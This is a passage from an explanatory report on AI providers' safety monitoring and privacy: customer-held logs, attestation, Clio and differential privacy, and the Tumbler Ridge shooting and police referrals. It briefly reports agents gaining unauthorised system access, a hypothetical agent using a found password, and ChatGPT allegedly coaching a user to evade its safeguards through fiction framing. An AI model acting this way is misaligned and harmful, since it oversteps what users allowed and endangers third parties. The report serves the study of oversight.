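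OpenAI's Private Safety Processing would work in much the same way, but OpenAI also plans to offer storage on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. The bigger difference is that OpenAI would receive the category and severity of each alert and could use them to decide whether to act against the account. Anthropic says EFS flags go directly to the customer, whose staff "take it from there".

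Eight members of a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest American banks helped design EFS. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, they wanted to know who holds the data, who holds the keys, what automated review can access and when a person may look at the data. The table below compares the designs on similar points.

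| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Public beta for eligible organisations | Unclear; in testing with early customers in August |
| Where the data sits | With Anthropic, or with the cloud company on Bedrock and Google Cloud | In the customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses | On the customer's infrastructure, or encrypted on OpenAI's |
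| Who holds the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer, if it chooses | The customer |
| Who receives the flag | The provider | The customer | The customer; OpenAI gets only category and severity |
| Who may read the content | A small group of approved reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |
| Exceptions | Flagged text, for up to two years; text the law requires Anthropic to keep | Tools that need storage; possibly the same exceptions as the 30-day rule | Suspected child sexual abuse images, which OpenAI keeps for manual review |

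Separate logs make it harder to detect an attacker who has stolen logins at two companies and divides the work between them, because each company's log contains only part of the pattern. To combine the parts, the provider's software would have to carry information from one customer's log to another's, which regulated customers want to prevent. A provider that holds everyone's text in one place does not have this problem. Labels might offer a compromise, because customers may object less to sharing a category and a date than to sharing their text.

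### One log for the agent and the person

Pogorelec notes that EFS can detect both people who misuse agents and agents that go beyond their users' intentions. Such an agent might exploit a software flaw to get into an internal database that nobody asked it to open. Anthropic has reason to be concerned about this, having reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents.

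The same record serves both purposes, and it is hard to see how a provider could separate them. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to fix a slow report, and the agent might find a password in an old file and use it to open the payroll database. The log of the agent's actions looks the same whether the agent chose to do this or the engineer told it to. To find out which happened, a reviewer has to read the engineer's instructions, probably including those from earlier in the week. The log could clear the engineer of blame only because it also recorded what the engineer was doing.

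Customer-held logs protect a company's secrets from its AI provider, but they give employees no protection from the company and may expose them more, since the employer now receives alerts based on weeks of each person's requests. Anthropic says that businesses have long monitored their staff for "insider risk" and now want help to monitor agents. An employer could easily start using a system that does both to check who is looking for another job or talking to a union. This would be function creep, and moving the log from Anthropic to the customer would not prevent it.

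Employers' records of how their staff use Claude can also last much longer than 30 days. Businesses can retrieve these records through Anthropic's Compliance API. Anthropic keeps the API's activity feed for six years. By default, it keeps transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines for the same period, except where ZDR applies. A company that has negotiated strict limits on Anthropic's safety log may therefore still have access to detailed records of its employees' use.

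### What confidential computing could prove

A customer's encryption key protects the log from thieves who copy the storage and from curious staff at the provider. It does not hide the text from the monitoring software, which has to decrypt a message before analysing it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* distinguishes a promise that employees cannot see the data from a promise that the company's systems cannot. Whoever administers an ordinary computer can also usually copy what is in its memory while a program is running, including decrypted messages.

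Confidential computing addresses this weakness by processing data inside hardware designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading it. The processor encrypts an area of memory and holds the key internally, so other programs on the machine, including those the operator controls, can read only encrypted data.

The customer still needs to know which program is running inside the protected area. Remote attestation provides a way to check from a distance:

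1. The processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the program in the protected area.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The customer's computer verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a program that the customer, or an auditor it trusts, has already inspected.
4. If they match, the customer's computer releases the key to the log. If they do not, the log stays encrypted.

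This would let customers test the promise that "our staff cannot read your data". Frontier Research's *Fortanix Makes Kubernetes AI Earn Its Keys. The Trust Perimeter Just Moved* (2026) describes one such product, from the security company Fortanix, that requires attestation before it decrypts sensitive AI work. Cisco had validated it only on a single node, roughly one machine, which is weak evidence that the method is ready for a provider with millions of users.

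Attestation also has limits. A matching fingerprint proves that the inspected program is running, but a program the auditor approved can still define misuse badly. Each update changes the fingerprint, so if a provider revises its classifiers every week to keep up with attackers, someone has to inspect 52 versions a year or trust the provider's word about most of them.

The alerts also need checking, because they leave the protected area. If an alert contains only one of 20 categories and one of five severity levels, there are only 100 possible alerts, so a single alert can reveal very little about the text. An alert with a written description could reveal a client's name or a planned merger without quoting the original. OpenAI's plan to receive only the category and severity therefore meaningfully limits what it can learn from an alert, as long as the list of categories stays short.

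Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, argues in the abstract of a talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, that confidential computing and attestation can offer stronger guarantees than policy alone. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. The abstract does not say that Private Safety Processing uses either technique, and OpenAI's August preview mentions only encryption and control of the keys. Anthropic's September announcement of EFS does not mention either technique. Both announcements give little technical detail, so the products may still use these techniques, but customers cannot rely on protections that the companies have not promised.

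Without attestation, customers under EFS can still turn on audit logging and see when the monitoring software opens their storage. A sudden jump in activity might reveal a problem, but access times do not show what the software did with the text. It also matters where the software runs. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, described the monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you". If the software runs entirely inside the customer's environment, the customer can block it from sending out anything except alerts, but if it runs on the provider's machines, the text leaves the customer's storage for every scan.

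As of September, neither company had published its specific criteria for judging activity unsafe or an independent audit of its design. An audit would help even without special hardware, because an outsider could examine the software, the staff's permissions and a sample of alerts. The criteria matter just as much, because a customer cannot tell whether monitoring is limited to serious threats without knowing how the company defines them.

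### Customers that review themselves

Sending a flag to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. A bank whose login has been stolen wants to know at once, and its staff know far better than Anthropic's whether an unusual request came from a real project. The bank also usually has good reason to act against a dishonest employee.

The arrangement fails when the customer is doing the harm. Suppose a company's managers use Claude to break into a competitor's network. A flag sent only to the company would alert the culprits that they have been detected, and they could then change their methods. The company might also delete or alter logs it stores itself, unless the provider's software can detect the tampering and suspend the service.

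OpenAI's design deals with this better, because OpenAI would learn the category and severity and could act without the customer's help. Anthropic relies more on choosing its customers. Companies have to apply for EFS, and Anthropic warns on its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* sign-up page that completing the form does not guarantee access. A large regulated bank is unlikely to commit crimes as a matter of policy, so careful selection removes much of the danger. But selection becomes less reliable as EFS opens to more customers, and Anthropic wants to make it broadly available.

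Gogia argues that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer, and even well-meaning customers may struggle with it. A bank with hundreds of security staff can handle a few more alerts a day, but a 20-person firm may have nobody to read them. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic's reviewers could have looked at a case that such a firm missed.

### Appeals without evidence

OpenAI's limited view causes a problem when the company suspends an innocent customer. If a vaccine laboratory is flagged for high-severity biological risk, for example, OpenAI's staff cannot read the text to check whether the software made a mistake. The laboratory can examine its own records and share the relevant part with OpenAI, and it may well win its appeal, but doing so means giving up the confidentiality it was paying for. If the records contain patients' data or a partner's secrets, the laboratory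 may have no right to share them and may have to accept the suspension.

Under the 30-day rule, an approved reviewer could correct a mistaken flag without asking the customer for anything. A privacy protection that prevents this review can make it harder to clear someone who was wrongly flagged. An independent reviewer with the necessary clearance could instead read the disputed text inside the customer's own environment and tell OpenAI only whether the flag was right. Attested software could also re-examine the case under more detailed rules, though it might repeat the original mistake.

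EFS avoids part of the difficulty because the customer's own staff confirm or dismiss the flag. The person who most needs an appeal may then be an employee whose employer acts on a Safety Case. That employee needs access to the underlying conversation, which the employer controls.

### What "zero" leaves out

Under EFS, unlike under an ordinary ZDR agreement, the customer's text goes into a log. The Stack, a technology news site, stresses that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, and *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that the 30-day requirement still applies. The software company MindStudio suggests "zero data custody" as a more accurate name, since Anthropic no longer holds the data but keeps permission to read it. MindStudio has its own products to sell, but its description is fair with respect to Anthropic's software.

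EFS therefore gives a customer that already had ZDR more privacy than the 30-day rule, but less than its agreement before June. The customer's cloud account now holds weeks of conversations that thieves could steal or a court could demand. By September, neither company had explained whether someone who sued the AI provider could also obtain logs on a customer's servers. But the customer chooses the security measures, and a break-in at Anthropic would no longer expose every customer's log at once.

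Anthropic's technical documentation applies the company's usual two-year limit on keeping flagged text to customers with ZDR, under a heading that refers to retention "regardless of arrangement". This is hard to reconcile with the statement that Anthropic keeps no copy once the text has reached the customer's storage. The two-year exception may apply only to the older agreements, or Anthropic may be reserving the right to copy flagged text before the transfer. A customer would need its contract to settle whether Anthropic can keep flagged text, because flagged conversations are often the most sensitive.

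Some of Claude's tools also fall outside both kinds of ZDR. If a developer lets Claude run programs on Anthropic's machines, Anthropic may keep the data from those sessions for up to 30 days. It keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block these tools, so a developer could move confidential data outside the agreement by switching one on. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* sensibly advises buyers to ask separately about prompts, responses, logs, technical data about usage, and safety signals.

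### Protections for businesses only

Neither replacement covers consumers. Axios reports that Private Safety Processing is for eligible enterprise and API customers and leaves the data settings of ChatGPT's free and paid personal plans unchanged. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* adds that ZDR never applied to those plans. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic's June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use its Mythos-class models. Personal Claude accounts therefore have weaker protection than enterprise ones, even when people use them for more sensitive matters, such as questions about a cancer diagnosis.

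Bargaining power explains much of the difference. Anthropic says it developed EFS with more than 100 customers and talked with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. These companies could refuse to buy the product until the terms improved. Anthropic loses very little revenue when an individual subscriber leaves, and it does not mention consulting individual subscribers in its account of the design.

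There are practical reasons too. The provider has to store consumers' saved chats anyway, and few people have a cloud account set up to hold a log. A business has a security team that can receive a flag about an employee, but a flag about a consumer would have to go to the person under suspicion. So a provider that wanted to stop an attacker with a personal account would need to receive at least some of the information itself.

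These reasons justify a different design for consumers, such as anonymous summaries or a private chat service, but not leaving out every protection that businesses receive. Anthropic offers eligible organisations an optional "access transparency" log under the 30-day rule. Consumers could benefit from a similar record of each time a reviewer opened their chats, which they could read without a security team. Perhaps the record could be delayed so that it did not alert a suspect during an investigation.

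## Anthropic's Clio and other ways to limit what a monitor sees

A provider can also keep the record of conversations itself, rather than leave it with customers, and show its analysts only anonymous summaries. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to do this, and Google has built one with a mathematical guarantee of anonymity. Both can show what large numbers of people do with a chatbot, but neither can identify a dangerous user while keeping everyone anonymous. When Anthropic looks for misuse, it therefore runs Clio without some of its privacy protections.

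### How Clio summarises conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, compare the tool to Google Trends, which shows what people search for but not who they are. Clio works in six steps:

1. A small Claude model reads each conversation and extracts "facets", or attributes, such as the language and the user's request. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details, so a long exchange about a kitchen repair might become "the user wanted help fixing a dishwasher".
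2. Another program converts each summary into 768 numbers that represent its meaning. A standard method called k-means then groups the summaries whose numbers are close together.
3. A larger Claude model reads 50 summaries from each group and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a title and a short description of the group.
4. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The limit on accounts matters because one person might have 200 conversations about the same lawsuit.
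5. Another model audits the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad topics down to thousands of narrow ones.

In 2024 this cost about $49 for 100,000 conversations, so a company could analyse a million for roughly $490.

### Tests of accuracy and privacy

To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 84% on artificial chats about harmful subjects. The lower figure may partly reflect poor test data, because Claude was reluctant to write realistic harmful chats. Staff also checked 200 real conversations and found that Clio had accurately summarised 98% of the flagged ones and 93% of the others.

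Clio can still exaggerate misuse. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Clio's descriptions sometimes reflect the worst interpretation, partly because the instructions favour groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Claude will find a fault in every conversation if an analyst asks it what went wrong in each one.

To test Clio's privacy protections, Anthropic ran an automated auditor on 5,000 real conversations. The auditor rated about 10% of the original texts as containing information that could identify a person or a small group. That share fell to about 1.5% in the first summaries and to zero in the final descriptions. The auditor was right on 98% of 1,237 test cases. These are good results for ordinary conversations, but nobody in this test was trying to defeat the protections.

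In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tried to work out a target's disease from the output of their own copy of Clio, which they ran on artificial medical chats. Their attacker could add conversations to the data and knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. When the copy used Claude models, the attacker identified the disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% from guessing without Clio's output. With the most vulnerable family of models, the attacker could extract the disease almost without error in 65% of cases. The main tests left out Clio's final audit, but the researchers tested such audits separately and found them unreliable.

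The attack worked less often on larger collections. With 100,000 chats and Claude models, it revealed the disease of only 2% of targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but too difficult to be worth the effort. It also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users from a set of published results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider attackers who add their own conversations. Most users face little risk, but anyone an attacker has a strong reason to target cannot rely on Clio's protections alone.

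### When results lead back to accounts

These privacy tests apply only to the research version. Tamkin and colleagues disclose that, for safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and the audit, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. Anthropic needs that link to identify which accounts to ban.

In one case, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated and found and removed a coordinated network. Clio also exposed accounts reselling access to Claude and others using an identical prompt structure for sexual role-play. Because it compares meanings, it caught several attempts at misuse that a search for matching text would have missed.

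Clio also revealed mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés, questions about computer security and questions about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and had missed many translations of sexually explicit text. Finding such errors protects innocent users, and analysts can do it without knowing anyone's name.

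Anthropic does not ban accounts on the basis of a Clio group alone. Its *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes Clio as one of several tools used in investigations that ended in bans. Anthropic uses Clio to look for patterns across many users, and another of those tools, hierarchical summarisation, to examine individual users' interactions in depth.

*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) announced in August that Clio was now called Anthropic Insights and that teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR had each used the research version to study about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only grouped results. When such a study reveals misuse, Anthropic passes these results to its safety team. The results don't identify anyone, but the team could then run the safety version on the same subject, so an anonymous study could lead to an investigation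 of identifiable people.

Anthropic's use of Clio for the 2024 US election illustrates the dual-use argument. Anthropic had Claude select conversations that related to US politics or voting, "even if only loosely", and then ran Clio on them. Staff removed some accounts, mostly for producing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules prohibit. The aim was to prevent election interference, but a government looking for its opponents could start by selecting the same conversations. Anthropic has set useful limits, restricting access to the results and not letting Clio analyse conversations by location, but it can also change them.

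### Differential privacy

Clio's anonymity depends partly on language models following their instructions. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect a published result.

Let x and x′ be two collections of conversations that are identical except that one contains a single extra conversation. Let M be the program that produces the published result, using some randomness. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E:

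Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values give stronger protection. δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions and can be zero. If ε is 0.5 and δ is zero, e^ε is about 1.65, so adding someone's conversation can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely. A reader of the result therefore learns little about whether that conversation was in the collection.

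A program can meet this limit by adding random noise to its counts. A common choice is Laplace noise, which averages zero. Its scale is the most that one conversation can change the count, divided by ε, which here is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. Its standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 2.8. Suppose each user has one conversation, and the program publishes a group only if its noisy count is at least 20.

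| True number of users | Noisy count in 95% of cases | Chance that the group appears |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 to 9 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 500 | 494 to 506 | Practically certain |

The group of 3 is left out, while the count for the group of 500 is wrong by only about 1%. A fixed minimum of 20 without noise would be less safe, because someone who knew that a group had 19 other members could tell from its publication that a twentieth person belonged to it.

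The protection weakens for a person with several conversations in the collection, because the values of ε add up. For ten conversations, the combined limit is ε = 5, so including them can make a result up to 148 times as likely.

### How Google's Urania compares with Clio

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google. *SHIP* (2026), a paper on a newer method, treats this system as a differentially private version of Clio. Urania groups conversations with a differentially private method, adds noise to the group sizes and drops small groups. It then chooses up to five keywords for each conversation from a prepared list and adds noise to the keyword counts. A language model writes each group's description from the most common keywords, without seeing the conversations, so the privacy guarantee holds even if the model ignores its instructions.

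Clio's code was not public, so Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy. At the weakest privacy setting, Urania captured 72% of the topics that the copy found. At the strongest, it captured 8%, and the number of descriptions fell from about 3,700 to 300. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the copy put the chat under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

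An AI judge nevertheless preferred Urania's descriptions in 62% to 70% of comparisons. This is weak evidence of quality, because both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the judge scored the descriptions separately.

The researchers also tested whether the output revealed that one sensitive conversation was present. On a scale where 0.5 means random guessing and 1 means perfect detection, the detector scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. Urania did better, but the test used ε = 21, at which the formal limit is a factor of about 1.3 billion. A guarantee that loose is almost worthless, so the low score reflects the simplicity of this detector more than what a determined attacker could learn.

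Larger collections make strong guarantees more practical, because the groups grow while the noise stays the same size. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating and editing images. They kept the total ε at or below 0.04, so one conversation could change the probability of any result by at most about 4%. They still obtained roughly 800 groups and could compare how people made advertisements, teaching materials and viral pictures, without looking at any images or prompts. This is good evidence that companies can study trends without letting staff read private chats.

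Urania protects only what leaves the system, and Google still holds the original conversations.

### Why strong anonymity hides a rare attacker

A safety alarm has to react to one person's conversation, which differential privacy is designed to prevent. Suppose an alarm has a 1% chance of going off when no dangerous conversation is present. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, adding a dangerous conversation can raise that chance to at most 1.65%. To catch such a conversation 90% of the time, e^ε would have to be at least 90, which requires an ε of about 4.5. That higher ε would also make everyone else's protection much weaker. Better software cannot avoid this trade-off because it follows from the definition of differential privacy.

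Clio has no formal guarantee of privacy, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Anonymous summaries can reveal a network of 500 spam accounts, a new kind of fraud or a classifier that flags too many innocent people. To find one person planning a poisoning, a provider has to examine individual messages. It can still use anonymous summaries for everything else and let staff open an identifiable chat only after it has been flagged.

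### Services whose operators cannot read chats

Some services go further and prevent the operator from reading any conversation. This is harder for a chatbot than for a messaging app, because the model needs readable text to produce an answer. Two people can encrypt their messages so that the company carrying them cannot read them, but Axios' *OpenAI is "very serious" about encryption* (2025) points out that a chatbot's provider is one end of the conversation.

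Apple's Private Cloud Compute processes requests on Apple's servers without making the data broadly available to the company. Confer, a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, founder of the messaging app Signal, uses confidential computing to hide chats from its operator. According to heise online's *Confer*, the encryption keys stay on the user's device. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot* adds that people with the right skills can check the code on the server. Tinfoil offers a similar service with open-weight models such as Kimi, Gemma and GLM.

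An operator that cannot read chats cannot investigate them, refer them to the police or give a court a readable copy. The model can still refuse a request, and a filter inside the protected hardware could block one without reporting it. But a filter that keeps no records would miss slow-moving attacks.

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, there is no operator. Forkast reports that people can copy the Kimi K3 model, run it offline and quickly remove its safeguards. But the files take up 1.4 terabytes, so just holding them in memory would take 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Many people who want to use the full model will have to rent computers, and the owner of those computers may notice a large operation. Smaller models run on a laptop but can do less.

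### Whether monitoring merely moves misusers

Many misusers have not switched to a private service or a local model. If they all did, monitoring would reduce honest users' privacy and prevent very little misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases of hacking, fraud, biological misuse and other abuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. These cases occurred even though Anthropic had already published several reports on how it catches such people. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), almost all the cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case involving its stronger Fable and Mythos models was one of distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another.

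These cases show that some misusers stay, but Anthropic cannot count those who leave. They are probably more careful than average and may be more dangerous.

One reason to stay with monitored models is that they are better, but that advantage is shrinking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind the leaders, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. Monitoring a new ability may therefore delay an attacker who is willing to switch by only about half a year. Software companies can use that time to fix weaknesses before everyone has a model that can exploit them, since nobody can recall the copies of an open model after its release.

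Displacement reduces the benefit of monitoring without eliminating it in this invented example. Suppose a provider has 100 misusers and its monitoring stops half of those who stay. If nobody leaves, it stops 50. If 40 leave, it stops 30 of the remaining 60. If 10 of the 40 who left then fail because the alternative is weaker or harder to use, monitoring has prevented 40 cases in total. That total would fall towards 30 as open models improve.

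Displacement also weakens the case for more intrusive monitoring, because the most careful attackers could leave while every honest user who stays would face closer scrutiny. Private services also give honest users an alternative, which reduces the power of any one company that monitors its customers.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

A developer can also make the model less useful to attackers, which requires no monitoring. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

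The share of tasks the model failed therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. The removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models, probably in part because hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot had good reason to keep improving.

This safeguard covers every copy of the model, including those that run offline, and works without anyone reading conversations. But it makes the model less helpful to security engineers who need to test their own systems. Anyone with a copy could try to restore the missing knowledge through further training, but that takes suitable data, computing power and skill, which many would-be attackers lack.

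## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and reports to police

In June 2025 OpenAI's monitoring flagged a ChatGPT user describing gun violence. The company banned the account but did not tell the police. Eight months later the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. Victims' families and the provincial government have sued OpenAI, which says it would report such an account under its current rules. With a lower threshold for reporting, companies catch more dangerous people but also send more innocent people's conversations to the police.

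### From the flag to the shooting

OpenAI's automated system flagged extensive activity on the account involving scenarios of gun violence, according to Mother Jones (2026). The system raised several flags that month, according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to Canadian ministers (Owen and Hayes, 2026). A group of employees debated whether to notify the police. The company's leaders decided against it because they did not see a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, which OpenAI required before making a report. OpenAI closed the account for misuse. The Wall Street Journal first reported these events, and OpenAI later confirmed them.

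On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, shot dead her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher's aide at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before killing herself, as The Canadian Press (2026) reported. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI contacted investigators after the attack. Once the killer's name was public, the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI's vice-president of global policy disclosed this in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return had missed her.

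Van Rootselaar's second account shows how little a ban achieves by itself. The ban kept her off ChatGPT only until she opened that account, and it prevented OpenAI from seeing how her conversations on the first one might have developed. OpenAI was worried enough to ban her, but nobody was then responsible for finding out whether she was dangerous.

The public still knows little about what the chats contained. In September, Mother Jones published details of alleged exchanges, which the Canadian Press summarised in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). ChatGPT allegedly gave a vivid description of a shotgun's effectiveness in a classroom and advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. If that is accurate, the model failed as well as the referral process, and a refusal would not have reduced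 anyone's privacy. It would be unfair to blame the reviewers of June 2025 for missing anything she wrote later on the second account.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting. OpenAI is challenging the order, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Canadian Press, 2026).

### The looser threshold

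O'Leary told Solomon on 26 February that OpenAI had made its criteria for police referrals more flexible. The new criteria allow for cases where a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing in a chat. Mental-health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered Van Rootselaar's first account today, it would refer her to the police.

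It is unclear when the criteria changed. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had started working with the experts "several months ago". Global News asked when the changes took effect, after getting no answer to similar questions the day before. If OpenAI loosened the criteria before the shooting, it already had the records of a banned user who met the new test and could have found her by reviewing old cases.

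In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to refer it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). The request was very broad, because most flags probably concern people who pose no danger. A review of only the accounts that OpenAI had already banned for violent content would have included Van Rootselaar's and exposed far fewer people. Either review would depend on stored conversations, which is an argument for keeping the records of such bans longer than ordinary chats.

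O'Leary also promised direct points of contact for the Canadian police and more transparency about referrals. Her letter does not include the number of users OpenAI has reported. To judge the new criteria, outsiders would need to know that number, how many referrals the police found useful, and how many concerned people who had planned nothing.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 1,000 of whom are planning violence. A classifier detects 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else. It will flag 900 planners and about 100,000 innocent people. Fewer than 1 in 100 flags will be correct, despite the low error rate, because innocent users outnumber planners by about a million to one.

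The 0.01% in this example is the share of innocent *users* the classifier flags. An error rate of 0.01% per *message* would affect far more people. If each user sent 1,000 harmless messages and the errors were independent, each user's chance of at least one false flag would be 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%, and the classifier would wrongly flag about 95 million people. Real errors would cluster among users such as crime novelists, so fewer people would be affected, but a provider that advertises a low error rate should say whether the rate is per user or per message.

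Human review removes most of the false flags. The table continues the example with two invented standards for calling the police. Under the strict standard, reviewers refer 30% of the flagged planners and 0.1% of the flagged innocent people. Under the flexible one, they refer 80% of the planners and 2% of the innocent people.

| Stage (all numbers invented) | People planning violence | Innocent people | Share who are planning violence |
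|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 900 | About 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Referred under the strict standard | 270 | 100 | 73% |
| Referred under the flexible standard | 720 | 2,000 | 26% |

The strict standard makes a referral very credible but misses 730 of the 1,000 planners, while the flexible standard misses 280. Switching to the flexible standard adds 450 planners and 1,900 innocent people to the referrals, or about four innocent people for each additional planner. If the police stopped one in ten of those additional planners, the switch would prevent 45 attacks, and about 42 more innocent people would be referred for each attack prevented.

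Many people would accept that exchange if an officer only telephoned. It looks worse if armed officers arrive at the home of someone in a mental-health crisis, or if the police keep a file on everyone whose name they receive. The right threshold for reporting therefore depends partly on how the police respond, which the provider does not control.

Staff time is a minor expense in this example. At 15 minutes per case, reviewing 100,900 flags takes about 25,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 16 people. The loss of privacy is a bigger problem, because employees read the private conversations of 100,000 people who have done nothing wrong. Reviewers may also become less alert when only about one case in 112 is real.

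Better classifiers would reduce both problems, but intent is hard to infer from text. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* describes pilot studies in which language models responded well to explicit statements of suicidal intent but recognised ambiguous or passive ones inconsistently. These studies concerned suicide, and their findings may not apply to violence towards others. Still, O'Leary gave a similar reason for loosening the criteria: a dangerous user may never state the plan.

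### Whether a call would have prevented the attack

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Families of victims had filed seven lawsuits in April, and survivors filed 30 more in September (The New York Times, 2026). The September suits cite the failure to call the police and also allege that ChatGPT induced Van Rootselaar to carry out the attack (The Guardian, 2026).

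The families have a strong case that OpenAI should have done more. Its employees had considered calling the police, and its leaders thought the account bad enough to close. A call would have been easy for the company, and the people at the school had no way to learn of the danger themselves. The police would then have had eight months to speak to Van Rootselaar and her family and to ask about guns in the home.

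It is harder to show that the call would have prevented the shooting. The police would have needed lawful grounds to search the home or take any weapons, and descriptions of violent scenarios might not have provided them. The case also looks clearer in hindsight than it could have in June 2025. To judge the decision fairly, a court would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI had banned and how many of those users never hurt anyone. Failing to report the accounts was reckless if there were only five, but the decision is easier to defend if there were 50,000. Even then, reviewers could have given priority to the most detailed threats.

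### Permission to warn the police

American law mostly lets the provider decide whether to report a user to the police. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) explains that the Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts companies' access to users' communications but makes several exceptions. One allows a provider to disclose information in an emergency, when it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious physical injury, but the provider has no clear obligation to do so.

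This rule suits cases that need judgement, because a provider can weigh the whole conversation and has no legal reason to report a novelist just to protect itself. But nobody outside the provider sees the cases it decides not to report, so it can set its threshold for its own convenience. Van Rootselaar's case became public only because she carried out an attack and journalists learned of the earlier debate about whether to report her.

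The exception may also have encouraged companies to set their thresholds high. OpenAI's requirement of an "imminent" risk resembles the law's requirement of immediate danger. A provider that reports a serious but less urgent threat may need another legal basis, such as the user's consent. Technology companies usually claim to have obtained consent through their privacy policies, but de Mello Barreto notes that critics often question whether this is legally sufficient. Legislators who want earlier warnings could clarify when companies may report threats without requiring them to do so.

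### A duty to report without a duty to search

United States law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material that they find, but does not require them to look for it.

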